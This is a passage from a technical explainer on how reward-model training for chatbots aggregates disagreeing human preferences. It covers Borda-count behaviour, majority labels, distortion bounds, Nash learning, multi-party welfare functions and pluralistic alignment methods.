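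Broad acceptance of an answer does not protect a minority with a lot at stake. Suppose 80 of 100 students prefer an answer without the Pell Grant information by 0.1 on a shared utility scale, while the other 20 prefer the answer that includes it by 1. Including the information gives higher total utility, because the 20 students gain 20 in total and the 80 lose 8. But the comparisons count 80 students against 20, so the fitted reward favors leaving it out. Theorists call the worst-case loss of this kind "distortion."

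Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that no algorithm can reliably recover people's average reward from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data and only two raters and two responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to people's utilities by least squares would recover the average, but this requires numerical utilities on a common scale, which someone has to set.

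Raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three people who like blue best claim to prefer green to red, red falls to 4 points, green rises to 5, and blue wins with 6.

### Majority labels give a different rule

Halpern and Micha report that many prominent projects reduce each comparison to a majority label before fitting the reward, so a 55 to 45 split looks the same as a unanimous vote. With these labels, a response's average win rate is the share of majority votes it wins. Ranking options by the number of pairwise majorities they win is called *Copeland's rule*.

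In the color example, blue beats both red and green 3 to 2, so it wins two majority votes while red wins one. Taking the majority label first therefore changes the winner from red to blue. In the 100-person example, B still comes first, but C now ranks ahead of A instead of tying with it. In the earlier 23-person election, which has a majority cycle, each of the three responses wins one majority vote, so all three tie, whereas the Borda count puts C first.

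A developer may see majority labels as a way to remove noise, without intending to change how the system treats disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains baseline reward models both with and without majority labels. In some datasets, many comparisons have no majority. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that two experts judged each comparison in MultiPref and disagreed 50.1 percent of the time, so the developer's tie-breaking convention decides the experts' "majority" label on about half of the items.

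One theoretical result seems to conflict with the Borda theorem. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues proved that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single rater labels each comparison. This is probably because a single label, like a majority label, counts entirely for one option. But a single label is a much less reliable guide than a majority label to what most people want, since on a 55 to 45 split a randomly chosen rater sides with the minority 45 percent of the time.

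It is less clear how much majority labels affect real reward models. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) suggests that training classifiers of hateful and offensive posts on majority labels makes them overconfident about posts that people disagree about. It covers one dataset and one family of models, and it presents the extension to RLHF reward models as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

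### Near-duplicate responses

Suppose 60 people prefer response X to response Y and 40 prefer Y. The developer's model then generates Y′, a slightly worse version of Y. The 60 rank the three responses X, Y, Y′, and the 40 rank them Y, Y′, X.

| Responses compared | Points for X | Points for Y | Points for Y′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 60 | 40 | |
| X, Y and Y′ | 120 | 140 | 40 |

Y now wins because all 100 people prefer it to Y′, even though nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. The fitted reward changes in the same way.

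Near-duplicates can change the winner even if people hardly care which version they get. Suppose the list of colors contains four shades of blue, and people split evenly between any two of them. Red's Borda score falls from 0.70 to 0.52, because it now has four opponents that beat it and only one that it always beats. Each blue scores 0.54, so blue wins. Halpern and Micha expect this problem to be common in language models, which tend to produce the same few answers in many wordings. How often each answer appears in the data may reflect the model that wrote it more than what people want.

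Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. The weight w(y) is the share of the space that is closer to y than to any other response in the data. They then minimize

L_w(r) = − Σ w(y) w(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ( r(y) − r(z) ) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²

The first sum covers all ordered pairs of responses, and the second term penalizes large scores, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The fitted reward ranks responses by their weighted average win rate, counting a comparison of a response with itself as a tie. If red and green each get a third of the weight and the four blues share the remaining third, red scores 0.63 and each blue scores 0.57. Red wins again, and the scores are the same as they would be with only one blue.

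Procaccia and colleagues prove that under this loss, adding a response that is close enough to an existing one changes the fitted rewards very little. The proof assumes that each rater's reward changes gradually between similar responses, so that people split almost evenly between near-duplicates. The example with X and Y breaks this assumption because everyone prefers Y to Y′. With weights of ½ for X and ¼ for each version of Y, Y still beats X by 0.575 to 0.55. Near-duplicates that differ noticeably in quality can therefore affect the result.

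The team tested the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. With ordinary training, descriptions focused on romance had the highest average reward, but adding near-duplicates to the data put art first. With the weighted loss, adding them hardly changed the rewards. The researchers built this case to show the problem, and they say it can't be used to judge how often near-duplicates cause problems in practice.

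The remedy also requires new choices. Halpern and Micha point out that the weights depend on how one represents the responses, measures distance and defines the whole space. For example, two refusals may differ only by a sentence that suggests a safer alternative. A measure based on wording might treat them as duplicates, while one based on usefulness to the person asking would not.

### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

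If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response has a higher Borda score, so the fitted reward respects unanimous preferences when each response's score can be set independently. Real reward models calculate all their scores from one shared set of parameters, which lets them score responses that no rater has seen. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that the fitted reward can then violate unanimous preferences, even for linear rewards, which multiply each feature of a response by a weight and add up the results.

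Some failures are unsurprising. If the only feature is length and everyone likes a medium-length answer best, no linear reward can put it first. The theorem is more interesting because it covers cases in which a linear reward that respects every unanimous preference exists, but minimizing the loss selects a different one. An example adapted from their proof has two features:

| Response | Extra length | Clarity |
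|---|---|---|
| A long, clear answer | 2 | 1 |
| A medium, clear answer | 1 | 1 |
| A short, unclear answer | 0 | 0 |

Sixty people like both features but care three times as much about clarity as about length, so they rank the responses from top to bottom. The other forty only want a short answer and rank them in reverse. Every pair therefore splits 60 to 40, and the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, at about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. A linear reward can produce exactly these scores by giving length a weight of 0.27 and clarity a weight of zero.

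Suppose the data also contain a near-copy of each response. Each copy is shorter by 0.01, and the copy of the unclear answer is also clearer by 0.005. All 100 people prefer this last copy to its original, the 60 because it is clearer and the 40 because it is shorter. But the copies barely change the fit, so the reward still depends almost entirely on length and gives this copy a lower score than its original. Getting this pair wrong adds almost nothing to the loss because the two scores are nearly equal. Giving clarity enough weight to correct the ranking would make the fit worse for the larger differences between the other responses.

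The theorem applies to a wide class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the published proof contains an incorrect parameter value, but the theorem still holds once it is corrected. Majority labels do not solve the problem either, because Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes violate unanimity.

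Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on their parameters. Their counterexamples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree d, they use d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or 112 for degree 10. These results don't show that the failure is likely in a reward model with billions of parameters.

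Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters most when a developer trains on a short list of written principles, because a large group of raters will rarely agree unanimously. If each principle counts as a voter, a response that is less helpful and more toxic than another could still receive a higher reward. They also find that linear rewards do respect unanimity when the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly, with differences of equal size, and some further assumptions hold. Real data will not look like this, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing which responses to compare. Even under these conditions, the reward may still contradict majority preferences.

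Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often such reversals happen with real preferences. They used data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. They sampled 500 cases in which five people had each ranked four statements, converted the statements into 768 numerical features with an existing language model, and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward. The fitted reward reversed 2.24 percent of the unanimous preferences and 22.71 percent of the other majority preferences. Some of the majority reversals would probably occur even if each statement could be given any score, since the Borda count can also go against majorities.

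The team's own method directly penalizes reversals. Using the same features, it produced a linear reward that reversed only 0.44 and 1.72 percent, so most of the errors came from the loss and not from missing information in the features. But the team computed these figures on the same preferences it used to fit the rewards, so they do not show how either method would do on new statements. A commercial reward model usually also learns its features during training, which Halpern and Micha describe as a reason to treat the linear model as a convenient special case. The commercial model's error rate could be quite different.

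### How optimization magnifies a lead

After fitting the reward, developers train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores while staying close to the original language model. In the standard version, they maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and original probabilities of each response, divided by a number β. If the training works perfectly, the chatbot gives each response y with probability

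π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(β r(y))

where π₀(y) is its probability under the original model. A larger β means a weaker penalty and more pressure toward high scores.

Suppose 70 percent of people prefer one of two responses, and the reward reflects this exactly, with a lead of 0.85. The chatbot then gives the majority's response this often:

| β | If the original model gave it 50% of the time | If the original model gave it 90% of the time |
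|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 2 | 84% | 98% |
| 5 | 99% | 99.8% |

The chatbot reproduces the 70–30 split only in the first case, where the original model was neutral and β is 1. The bias can also favor the minority. If the original model gave the majority's response 10 percent of the time and β is 1, the trained model gives it only 21 percent of the time.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that this problem remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In some cases, the theory predicts that the chatbot will always give one response and never the other, which the paper calls *preference collapse*. Replacing the KL penalty with other measures from the same broad family does not remove the bias. Such collapse may partly explain why instruction-tuned models are worse at predicting divided opinion.

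With more than two responses, optimization magnifies the lead of the Borda winner, which may not be the most popular first choice. In the 100-person example, only 20 people put B first, but the chatbot gives B about 97 percent of the time if the original model was neutral and β is 10.

The paper proposes a different penalty, designed to make the chatbot's responses match the split in human preferences. A developer who adopts it chooses another aggregation rule, which gives each view a share of responses proportional to its support. This may be fairer to the minority, but it satisfies fewer people. If users are split 70–30 between two responses and the chatbot picks at random in that ratio, without knowing who is asking, users get the response they prefer 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70 percent if it always gives the majority's.

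## What do explicit rules from social choice theory add?

Researchers have designed methods that let developers choose an aggregation rule explicitly and use it in training, instead of accepting whatever rule the training loss happens to apply. But many rules need more information than raters provide through pairwise comparisons.

### What comparisons leave out

In the earlier Pell Grant example, including the information gave the higher total utility because 20 students preferred including it by 1 unit of utility, while the other 80 preferred leaving it out by only 0.1. If every student always picks the answer they prefer, the comparisons show only that 80 students preferred leaving it out and 20 preferred including it. The data would be the same if all 100 students cared equally, but leaving the information out would then give the higher total utility.

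Real raters are less consistent, and their inconsistency says something about how much they care. Much of the theory assumes that a person with utilities u(y) and u(z) picks y over z with probability

σ( η( u(y) − u(z) ) )

Here utilities lie between 0 and 1, σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model, and η measures how reliably people choose the answer with the higher utility. If η is 2, the 80 students pick the answer they slightly prefer 55 percent of the time, while the other 20 pick theirs 88 percent of the time, so the answer with the Pell Grant information wins 54 percent of the comparisons. If η is 10, the 80 pick their preferred answer 73 percent of the time and the 20 almost always do, so the answer without the information wins 58 percent. People's choices show less about the strength of their preferences when they choose more reliably.

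This way of measuring strength works only if η is the same for everyone. A student who cares a great deal but answers in a hurry will look nearly indifferent. A theorist who assumes a shared η is therefore making an interpersonal comparison that choice data alone cannot confirm.

Procaccia and colleagues proved that even if the assumption holds, comparisons do not determine average utility. Halpern and Micha explain that because σ is curved, two populations can produce identical win rates and still differ in average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the same limit applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO also follows the Borda count.

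Rules that care about equality need still more information. Halpern and Micha compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1:

| Measure | 2 for everyone | 3 for half, 1 for half |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 2 | 2 |
| Product for one person from each half | 4 | 3 |
| Lowest utility | 2 | 1 |

A rule based on the average ranks the two responses equally, while one based on the product or the minimum ranks the first higher. Half the people prefer each response, so the comparisons split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent between them. One comparison per rater therefore isn't enough to determine which response an egalitarian rule should favor.

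Two comparisons per rater help because they show which answers come from the same person. Suppose raters see two similar pairs, each with a frank answer and a cautious one. About half of the raters will pick the same style both times if nobody cares about style, but nearly all will if some firmly prefer frankness and the others caution. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) goes further, proving that in its model two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, so a developer could optimize any social welfare function. One comparison per person is enough to maximize total utility.

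A difference in models explains why the last claim seems to contradict the result that comparisons do not determine the average. In the model behind the claim, each response is a list of features, a person's utility is a weighted sum of them, and everyone's weight vector has the same length. If the pairs differ equally in all directions, the average direction of a person's choices points along their own weights. Because the vectors have the same length, averaging over people then gives the population's average weights. But equal length is a convention for putting people on one scale, much like the normalizations discussed earlier, and it needs to be justified on other grounds.

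The zero point, which the product and the minimum depend on, also comes from the model. Comparisons cannot determine it because they depend only on differences. A linear model fixes it by assuming that a response whose features are all zero is worth zero to everyone.

Other kinds of feedback could provide some of the missing information. Halpern and Micha mention asking raters to pick the best of three responses and recording how long they take to decide, since a slow answer may indicate a weak preference. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also reports an argument for three-way feedback. All of these add information about the profile, but someone must still choose whether to aggregate by the average, the product or the minimum.

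### Choosing a lottery instead of a winner

Some rules are designed to use only pairwise comparisons. One of them returns a *maximal lottery*. A lottery assigns each response a probability, so the rule doesn't have to break a Condorcet cycle at an arbitrary point. If we draw one response from each of two lotteries, the margin is the share of people who prefer the first response minus the share who prefer the second. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every other lottery is at least zero.

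In the earlier three-voter cycle, two voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each majority has a margin of 1/3. Suppose a chatbot gives responses A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c.

- Against a rival that always gives A, the chatbot gains when it gives C and loses when it gives B, so its expected margin is (c − b)/3.
- Against a rival that always gives B, the margin is (a − c)/3.
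- Against a rival that always gives C, the margin is (b − a)/3.

These are all non-negative only if c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a, so all three must be equal. The maximal lottery therefore gives each response a probability of one third, as in rock, paper, scissors.

When the majorities differ in size, the probabilities also differ. In the earlier 23-person election, the maximal lottery gives B about 64 percent, A 27 percent and C 9 percent, although C wins under the Borda count. If one response beats each of the others, it gets all the probability. The chatbot in the 100-person example would therefore always give B, the partial answer.

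*Nash learning from human feedback*, a training method by Munos and colleagues, applies the same idea to a language model. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts what share of people prefer the first. The developer then looks for the policy π, meaning the chatbot's probabilities for its responses, that does best against its toughest rival:

π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

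P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a response from π wins a comparison with one from π′. In practice, developers compare the chatbot's responses with those from versions of itself and train it toward the responses that win. They also penalize it for moving away from the base model, as in RLHF.

Nash learning thus maximizes the chatbot's worst win rate. The developer must choose the raters and decide that head-to-head votes should settle disagreements, with each rater counting equally. In the earlier example of near-duplicates, adding a slightly worse copy of Y made Y win under the Borda count. Under Nash learning, X still wins because 60 of the 100 people prefer it to either version of Y. But Halpern and Micha note that near-copies can affect a maximal lottery no matter how close they are, although exact copies never do.

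The results also have drawbacks. In a cycle, two users who send the same request may get different answers by chance. When there is no cycle, a 51 percent majority can get its way every time, so a developer who wants to protect minorities would need a different rule, even though this one handles cycles well.

### How much utility a rule can lose

Since comparisons don't identify the response with the highest average utility, one can ask how far short a rule might fall. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapt a measure from voting theory. A rule's *distortion* is the largest value, over all possible populations, of

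(highest average utility that any policy could give) / (average utility of the policy the rule selects)

A rule with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible result, while a rule with a distortion of 5 may achieve only a fifth of it. The analysis assumes the S-shaped choice model above and an unlimited number of comparisons, so a shortage of data does not cause the loss.

Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable. Their proof uses a population like the following, where η is 10. About 4.8 percent of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each of the other responses and nothing from the special one. The first group almost always chooses the special response. Everyone else chooses against it only slightly more than half the time, because their preference is weak. These effects cancel, so every response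 wins half of its comparisons with every other, even though the special response has an average utility of 0.048, about five times that of any alternative. If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can do better than guess which response is special, and a guess is unlikely to be right when there are many responses.

For a general η, the unavoidable distortion is

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

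which is close to η/2 when η is large. Nash learning achieves exactly this, so no method can offer a better guarantee from such data. RLHF does worse. Without a limit on how far the chatbot may move from the base model, it selects the Borda winner, and its distortion lies between about η and a ceiling of order η².

| η | How often people choose a response that is better by 1 | Nash learning's distortion | Proven ceiling for RLHF |
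|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof for Nash learning is short. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1, the shape of σ implies that

σ( η(u − v) ) − ½ ≤ η( u/4 − ℓv ), where ℓ = ( σ(η) − ½ ) / η

Let u be the utility of a response from the Nash policy and v that of a response from the best possible policy, and average over people and responses. The left side of the inequality cannot be negative, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time against any rival. So a quarter of the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the best policy's average, and the ratio of the best average to the Nash average is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the formula above. The Borda count only guarantees that its winner does well against the average response, so the argument must compare the winner with the average response,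 and the average response with the best policy. The same loss can occur in both comparisons, which is why the Borda bound contains a square.

These figures describe the worst-case population, and ordinary populations may lose much less. The figures also require a true zero for utility. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities would change no choices, but the ratio between any two averages could then not exceed 2. A developer who uses distortion to choose between methods has therefore already accepted average utility as the goal and a particular scale for measuring it.

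RLHF can do much worse when developers limit how far the chatbot may drift from the base model. Suppose again that η is 10 and there are three answers:

| People | Favorite | Acceptable answer | Niche answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost everyone | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose also that the data hardly ever compare the acceptable answer with the niche one. Their rewards then depend on how often each beats the favorite. Both nearly always lose, but the niche answer wins slightly more often, about 2.5 times in 10,000 against 2.2, so it gets the higher reward. If the base model almost never writes the favorite and the limit on drift keeps it that way, RLHF moves the chatbot toward the niche answer, whose average utility is 1/500 that of the acceptable one. Nash learning compares only policies within the limit, so the favorite hardly affects the result. This method selects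 the acceptable answer, which beats the niche one in 73 percent of comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues prove that with such a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η, and can even be unbounded if the two responses in a comparison are not chosen independently. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee as before, measured against the best policy within the limit. But the exponential result relies on comparing responses that the base model rarely writes. Developers often collect comparisons between the model's own outputs, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be in that case. Halpern and Micha also cite a 2026 paper by Oko and colleagues whose subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

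The analysis also applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The leaderboard fits one Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, so the top-ranked model is the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, another model on the list could be about η times as useful on average as the top-ranked one. The leaderboard also compares new and highly ranked models more often than others, which concerns them because the ranking depends on which pairs users see.

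### The same guarantee for every group

Results can be good on average but poor for some groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the analysis to systems that know something about each user and can give different users different lotteries. If no user belonged to more than one group, a developer could run Nash learning on each group separately. But groups can overlap, so one person may be a woman, a parent and a coffee expert but can receive only one lottery. Training a separate lottery for every combination would quickly become impractical, since 20 groups allow more than a million combinations.

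The algorithm keeps one lottery per group and serves each user a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries. After each comparison, it updates the lotteries and weights of that user's groups. With enough data, every group on the list gets the best possible distortion bound at the same time, measured against the single lottery that would suit that group best. Smaller groups need more data overall because fewer raters belong to them. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response and the chatbot can give it within the limit on drift, that group's distortion approaches 1.

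Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on two sets of ratings, with lotteries over a few fixed options, and did not train a language model. The first set came from 3,369 people who had rated four coffees and belonged to six overlapping groups. The researchers simulated one comparison per person for training and measured utility with the ratings of people they had held out. They report the average distortion for whichever group fared worst:

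| Method | Coffee ratings by people | Ratings of six answers by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise algorithm | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, Nash learning was worse for the worst-off group than a random choice. It raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. In the second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 role-played people with different backgrounds and rated answers explaining why the sky is blue. We can learn little about real people from those results, because models predict individuals poorly.

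The algorithm optimizes the win rate within each named group, so someone must choose which groups to name. For the coffees, the researchers chose them by judgment, using a reserved sample of the ratings and having already seen the data. A minority that nobody names gets no guarantee of its own. Even for the named groups, the guarantee compares each one with its own best lottery and does not determine whether one group should give something up for another.

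### Choosing the welfare function openly

Multi-party RLHF makes that trade-off explicit. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) record which party gave each comparison, learn a separate reward function for each party, and combine the results with a social welfare function. A party may be one person or a group, as long as its preferences persist across prompts.

Their simplest example has two parties of equal size:

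| Party | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Second | 0 | ½ | 1 |

If a developer pools the comparisons, every pair of responses splits evenly, so B does not stand out as a compromise. If the developer uses a separate reward function for each party, a rule that maximizes the product or the minimum of the parties' rewards selects B. A rule that maximizes the average still leaves all three responses tied at ½.

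All three rules belong to one family. If a policy gives the M parties the values v₁ to v_M, its welfare is

W(v) = ( (v₁^α + … + v_M^α) / M )^(1/α)

With α = 1, this is the average. As α approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies by the product of the values and is called Nash welfare. Nash welfare shares only its name with Nash learning. As α falls toward minus infinity, it becomes the lowest value. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model of an AI that makes public decisions has a similar adjustable exponent.

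Zhong and colleagues separate two problems. The statistical problem is to learn what each party wants from limited data. Their method assumes that every party's reward function depends on the same few underlying combinations of features, so comparisons from one party help in learning the others. It then scores each policy under the least favorable rewards that the data still allow and chooses the policy with the best such score. The normative problem is to choose α. If d is the number of features, r the number of shared combinations and n the number of comparisons per party, the shortfall from the best policy under the chosen rule shrinks roughly in proportion to

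√( ( r² + d r² log(d) / M ) / n )

apart from a small term for the desired level of confidence and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. Four times as much data halves the shortfall. Better features or a stronger model could also reduce it. None of this gives a reason to prefer one value of α to another.

The method also requires deciding who counts as a party and how much weight each one gets. Zhong and colleagues give every party equal weight and call this "a modeling and normative choice". The effect of equal weighting depends on how the parties are counted. If the first party in the example registered as two parties with identical preferences, A would average two thirds and beat B under the average rule, but the minimum rule would still select B.

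Another input is a constant that the method adds to every reward to keep the values positive. The constant cancels out of every comparison, so comparison data cannot determine its value. It can still change the winner under Nash welfare, just as adding 1 to everyone's utilities changed which option had the largest product in the 100-person example. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and their guarantees hold only for the constant the developer has fixed.

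Making the rule explicit is still an improvement, because users can see that a developer chose, say, the minimum, and can object. In ordinary RLHF, the choice lies in the details of a loss function. But an explicit rule also lets raters work out what to aim for.

### Raters who exaggerate

Zhong and colleagues assume that raters answer honestly. They report that Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025) analyzed methods of this kind, including Zhong and colleagues' own, and found that raters can sometimes gain by misrepresenting their preferences. Discouraging misrepresentation may reduce collective welfare.

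Suppose policy A is worth 3 to the first party and 1 to the second, while policy B is worth 1.8 to both. The first party prefers A, but the minimum rule selects B. If the first party could get the system to record B as worth only 0.9 to it, the rule would select A, and the first party's real value would rise from 1.8 to 3.

Raters who give only comparisons can exaggerate a weak preference by always choosing the same answer. In the Pell Grant example with η = 2, the answer with the information won 54 percent of honest comparisons because the 80 students with a weak preference often chose it. If those students always picked the other answer, that answer would win 82 percent. Raters can therefore easily hide the inconsistency that reveals weak preferences, and a developer who relies on that inconsistency rewards them for hiding it.

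Changing the rule can reduce this problem but rarely removes it. In the 1970s, Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a voting rule picks a single winner and at least three options can win, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking, unless one voter is a dictator. If a system inferred preferences from evidence other than reports, people might try to influence that evidence, or the preferences themselves.

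### Changing what society values

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that research on manipulation has concentrated too much on tactical voting. He counts as manipulation any action that changes society's aggregate values in a way that suits the person who takes it. His examples cover the same three decisions as his earlier paper, and he distinguishes manipulating the design of a system from manipulating what happens once people use it:

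| Decision | Manipulating the design | Manipulating the use |
|---|---|---|
| Whose values count | Include only allies | Kill rivals |
| How to identify those values | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| How to combine them | Gerrymander | |

If one country builds a very powerful AI that will follow the combined values of everyone alive, a hostile country could change what the AI does by killing the first country's people. Past killings have a similar effect. According to Baum, Indigenous peoples tend to give more moral weight to nonhuman life and future generations, so a system that counts everyone now alive gives those values less influence than it would if there had been no genocide. If AI systems ever count as members of society, someone could also gain influence by making copies of the systems that share their values.

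A less dramatic form of manipulation matters more for present systems. Baum points out that because several designs are ethically defensible, designers can choose the one that gives the result they want and then defend it on principle. In the earlier 23-person election, each of the three responses could win under some defensible rule. A designer who could predict all 23 rankings would know in advance which rule to recommend to get the response they wanted. More capable models would make this easier, because they could predict each rule's result before anyone had agreed to it. One safeguard is to commit to a rule before seeing the predictions.

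Some attempts to change aggregate values are good. Baum's examples are ethics education and the campaign for women's right to vote, which gave a voice to people who should already have had one. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad. Baum argues that they can't derive it from society's aggregate values, because the standard helps determine what those values are. For instance, a rule that counts every living adult doesn't forbid killing some of them, since the dead no longer count.

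Baum suggests judging an attempt at influence by whether the existing collective process permits it, whether it improves decisions about whose values count and how to combine them, or whether it is right according to an ethical theory that does not depend on aggregation. The first test avoids circularity where legitimate laws already exist, because a society can use its current rules to judge changes to them. It doesn't help where no such process exists or where the process itself results from manipulation. He also mentions that designers could abandon social choice and build in some other ethical framework. They would then have to choose the framework themselves.

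## Can a system serve people who disagree without giving everyone the same answer?

Most of the rules discussed so far return one result for a whole group, either a single response or a lottery over several. But a chatbot talks to each user separately, so it could lay out several views or answer different people differently. *Pluralistic alignment* is the attempt to build systems that represent or serve differing values without always choosing one view over the others.

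### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralistic alignment, which later work has widely adopted. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of this research, illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50 percent of residents want a broad expansion, 30 percent want one with exemptions, and 20 percent want to keep current car access.

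| Form | What the system does | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the range of reasonable views | It explains all three positions |
| Steerable | Follows a stated perspective | Asked to put access for people with limited mobility first, it reasons from that priority |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | It favors broad expansion 50 percent of the time, exemptions 30 percent and current access 20 percent |

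The first form is named after the *Overton window*, political science's term for the ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for giving advice. Steerable pluralism suits users who want a system adapted to their own values, and distributional pluralism suits researchers who want to simulate a population, for example to test a survey. The forms can conflict, because a system that explains all three positions every time does not reproduce the shares of people who hold each one.

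### Several reward models instead of one

Multi-party RLHF, described earlier, learns a separate reward function for each party, so it needs to know which party made each comparison. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, need only the share of raters who preferred each response. They fit an *ensemble*, a set of reward functions r₁ to r_k with weights α₁ to α_k that add up to 1. Each function votes for whichever response it scores higher. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if the total weight of the votes for a response matches the share of people who prefer it. Its error is the average, over prompts and pairs of responses, of

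( Σ αⱼ · 1[ rⱼ(y) > rⱼ(z) ] − P(y ≻ z) )²

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A developer can then train a separate version of the chatbot on each reward function.

A small ensemble of reward functions can approximate how a population divides between two answers. Suppose we could draw k people at random and use their true reward functions with equal weights. If a share p of the population prefers y to z, the expected squared error for that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five functions would keep the typical error within 10 percentage points, however large the population. But nobody can observe people's true reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt where the shares are known.

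Their practical method builds the ensemble one reward function at a time. It fits the first function to the share of raters who preferred each response instead of to majority labels, fits each new function to the remaining error, and then readjusts the weights. They tested it with an 8-billion-parameter model on four datasets, three with human ratings and one with scores from other models. The baseline was the lowest error that any single reward function could achieve if it always picked one response in each pair. On a pair that splits 63 to 37, for example, its squared error is at least 0.37², or about 0.14. Ensembles of two to four functions had lower error than this baseline on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six functions.

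This is a fairly easy test of prediction, because a single model that outputs probabilities could predict 63 percent. An ensemble's advantage is that each function represents a coherent point of view on which a chatbot can be trained. The functions ranked sampled responses differently from one another, but the team used those rankings as a stand-in for trained chatbots.

Pairwise calibration also leaves out part of the preference profile. In the earlier 100-person example, a chatbot could answer a risky request in full (A), leave out the most dangerous details (B) or decline (C). The ensemble in the last column is perfectly calibrated to those 100 people:

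| Ranking | People | Weight in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 45 | 10% |
| A, C, B | 0 | 35% |
| B, C, A | 20 | 55% |
| C, B, A | 35 | 0% |

In both columns, 45 percent prefer A to B, 65 percent prefer B to C, and 55 percent prefer C to A. But no function in the ensemble puts C first, although 35 of the people do, so a chatbot that picked a function at random and gave that function's top-ranked response would never decline. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot show how many people like each response best. To find out, developers would have to ask raters to rank the responses or choose the best of several.

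The team suggests three ways to use a finished ensemble, one for each form of pluralism. A system could show the chatbots' answers side by side or merge them, choose the chatbot that fits a user's stated preference, or pick one at random according to the weights. For the risky request, the first method might show the dangerous details to every user, the second only to those who want them, and the third to a random selection of users. All three start from the same calibrated ensemble, so calibration gives no reason to choose one over another.

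### A model for each community

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, add diversity without retraining the main language model. They trained six small "community" models on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. When a question arrives, each community model writes a comment on it. What happens next depends on the form of pluralism:

- For Overton pluralism, the main model summarizes all the comments in one response.
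- For steerable pluralism, it selects the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its response on that.
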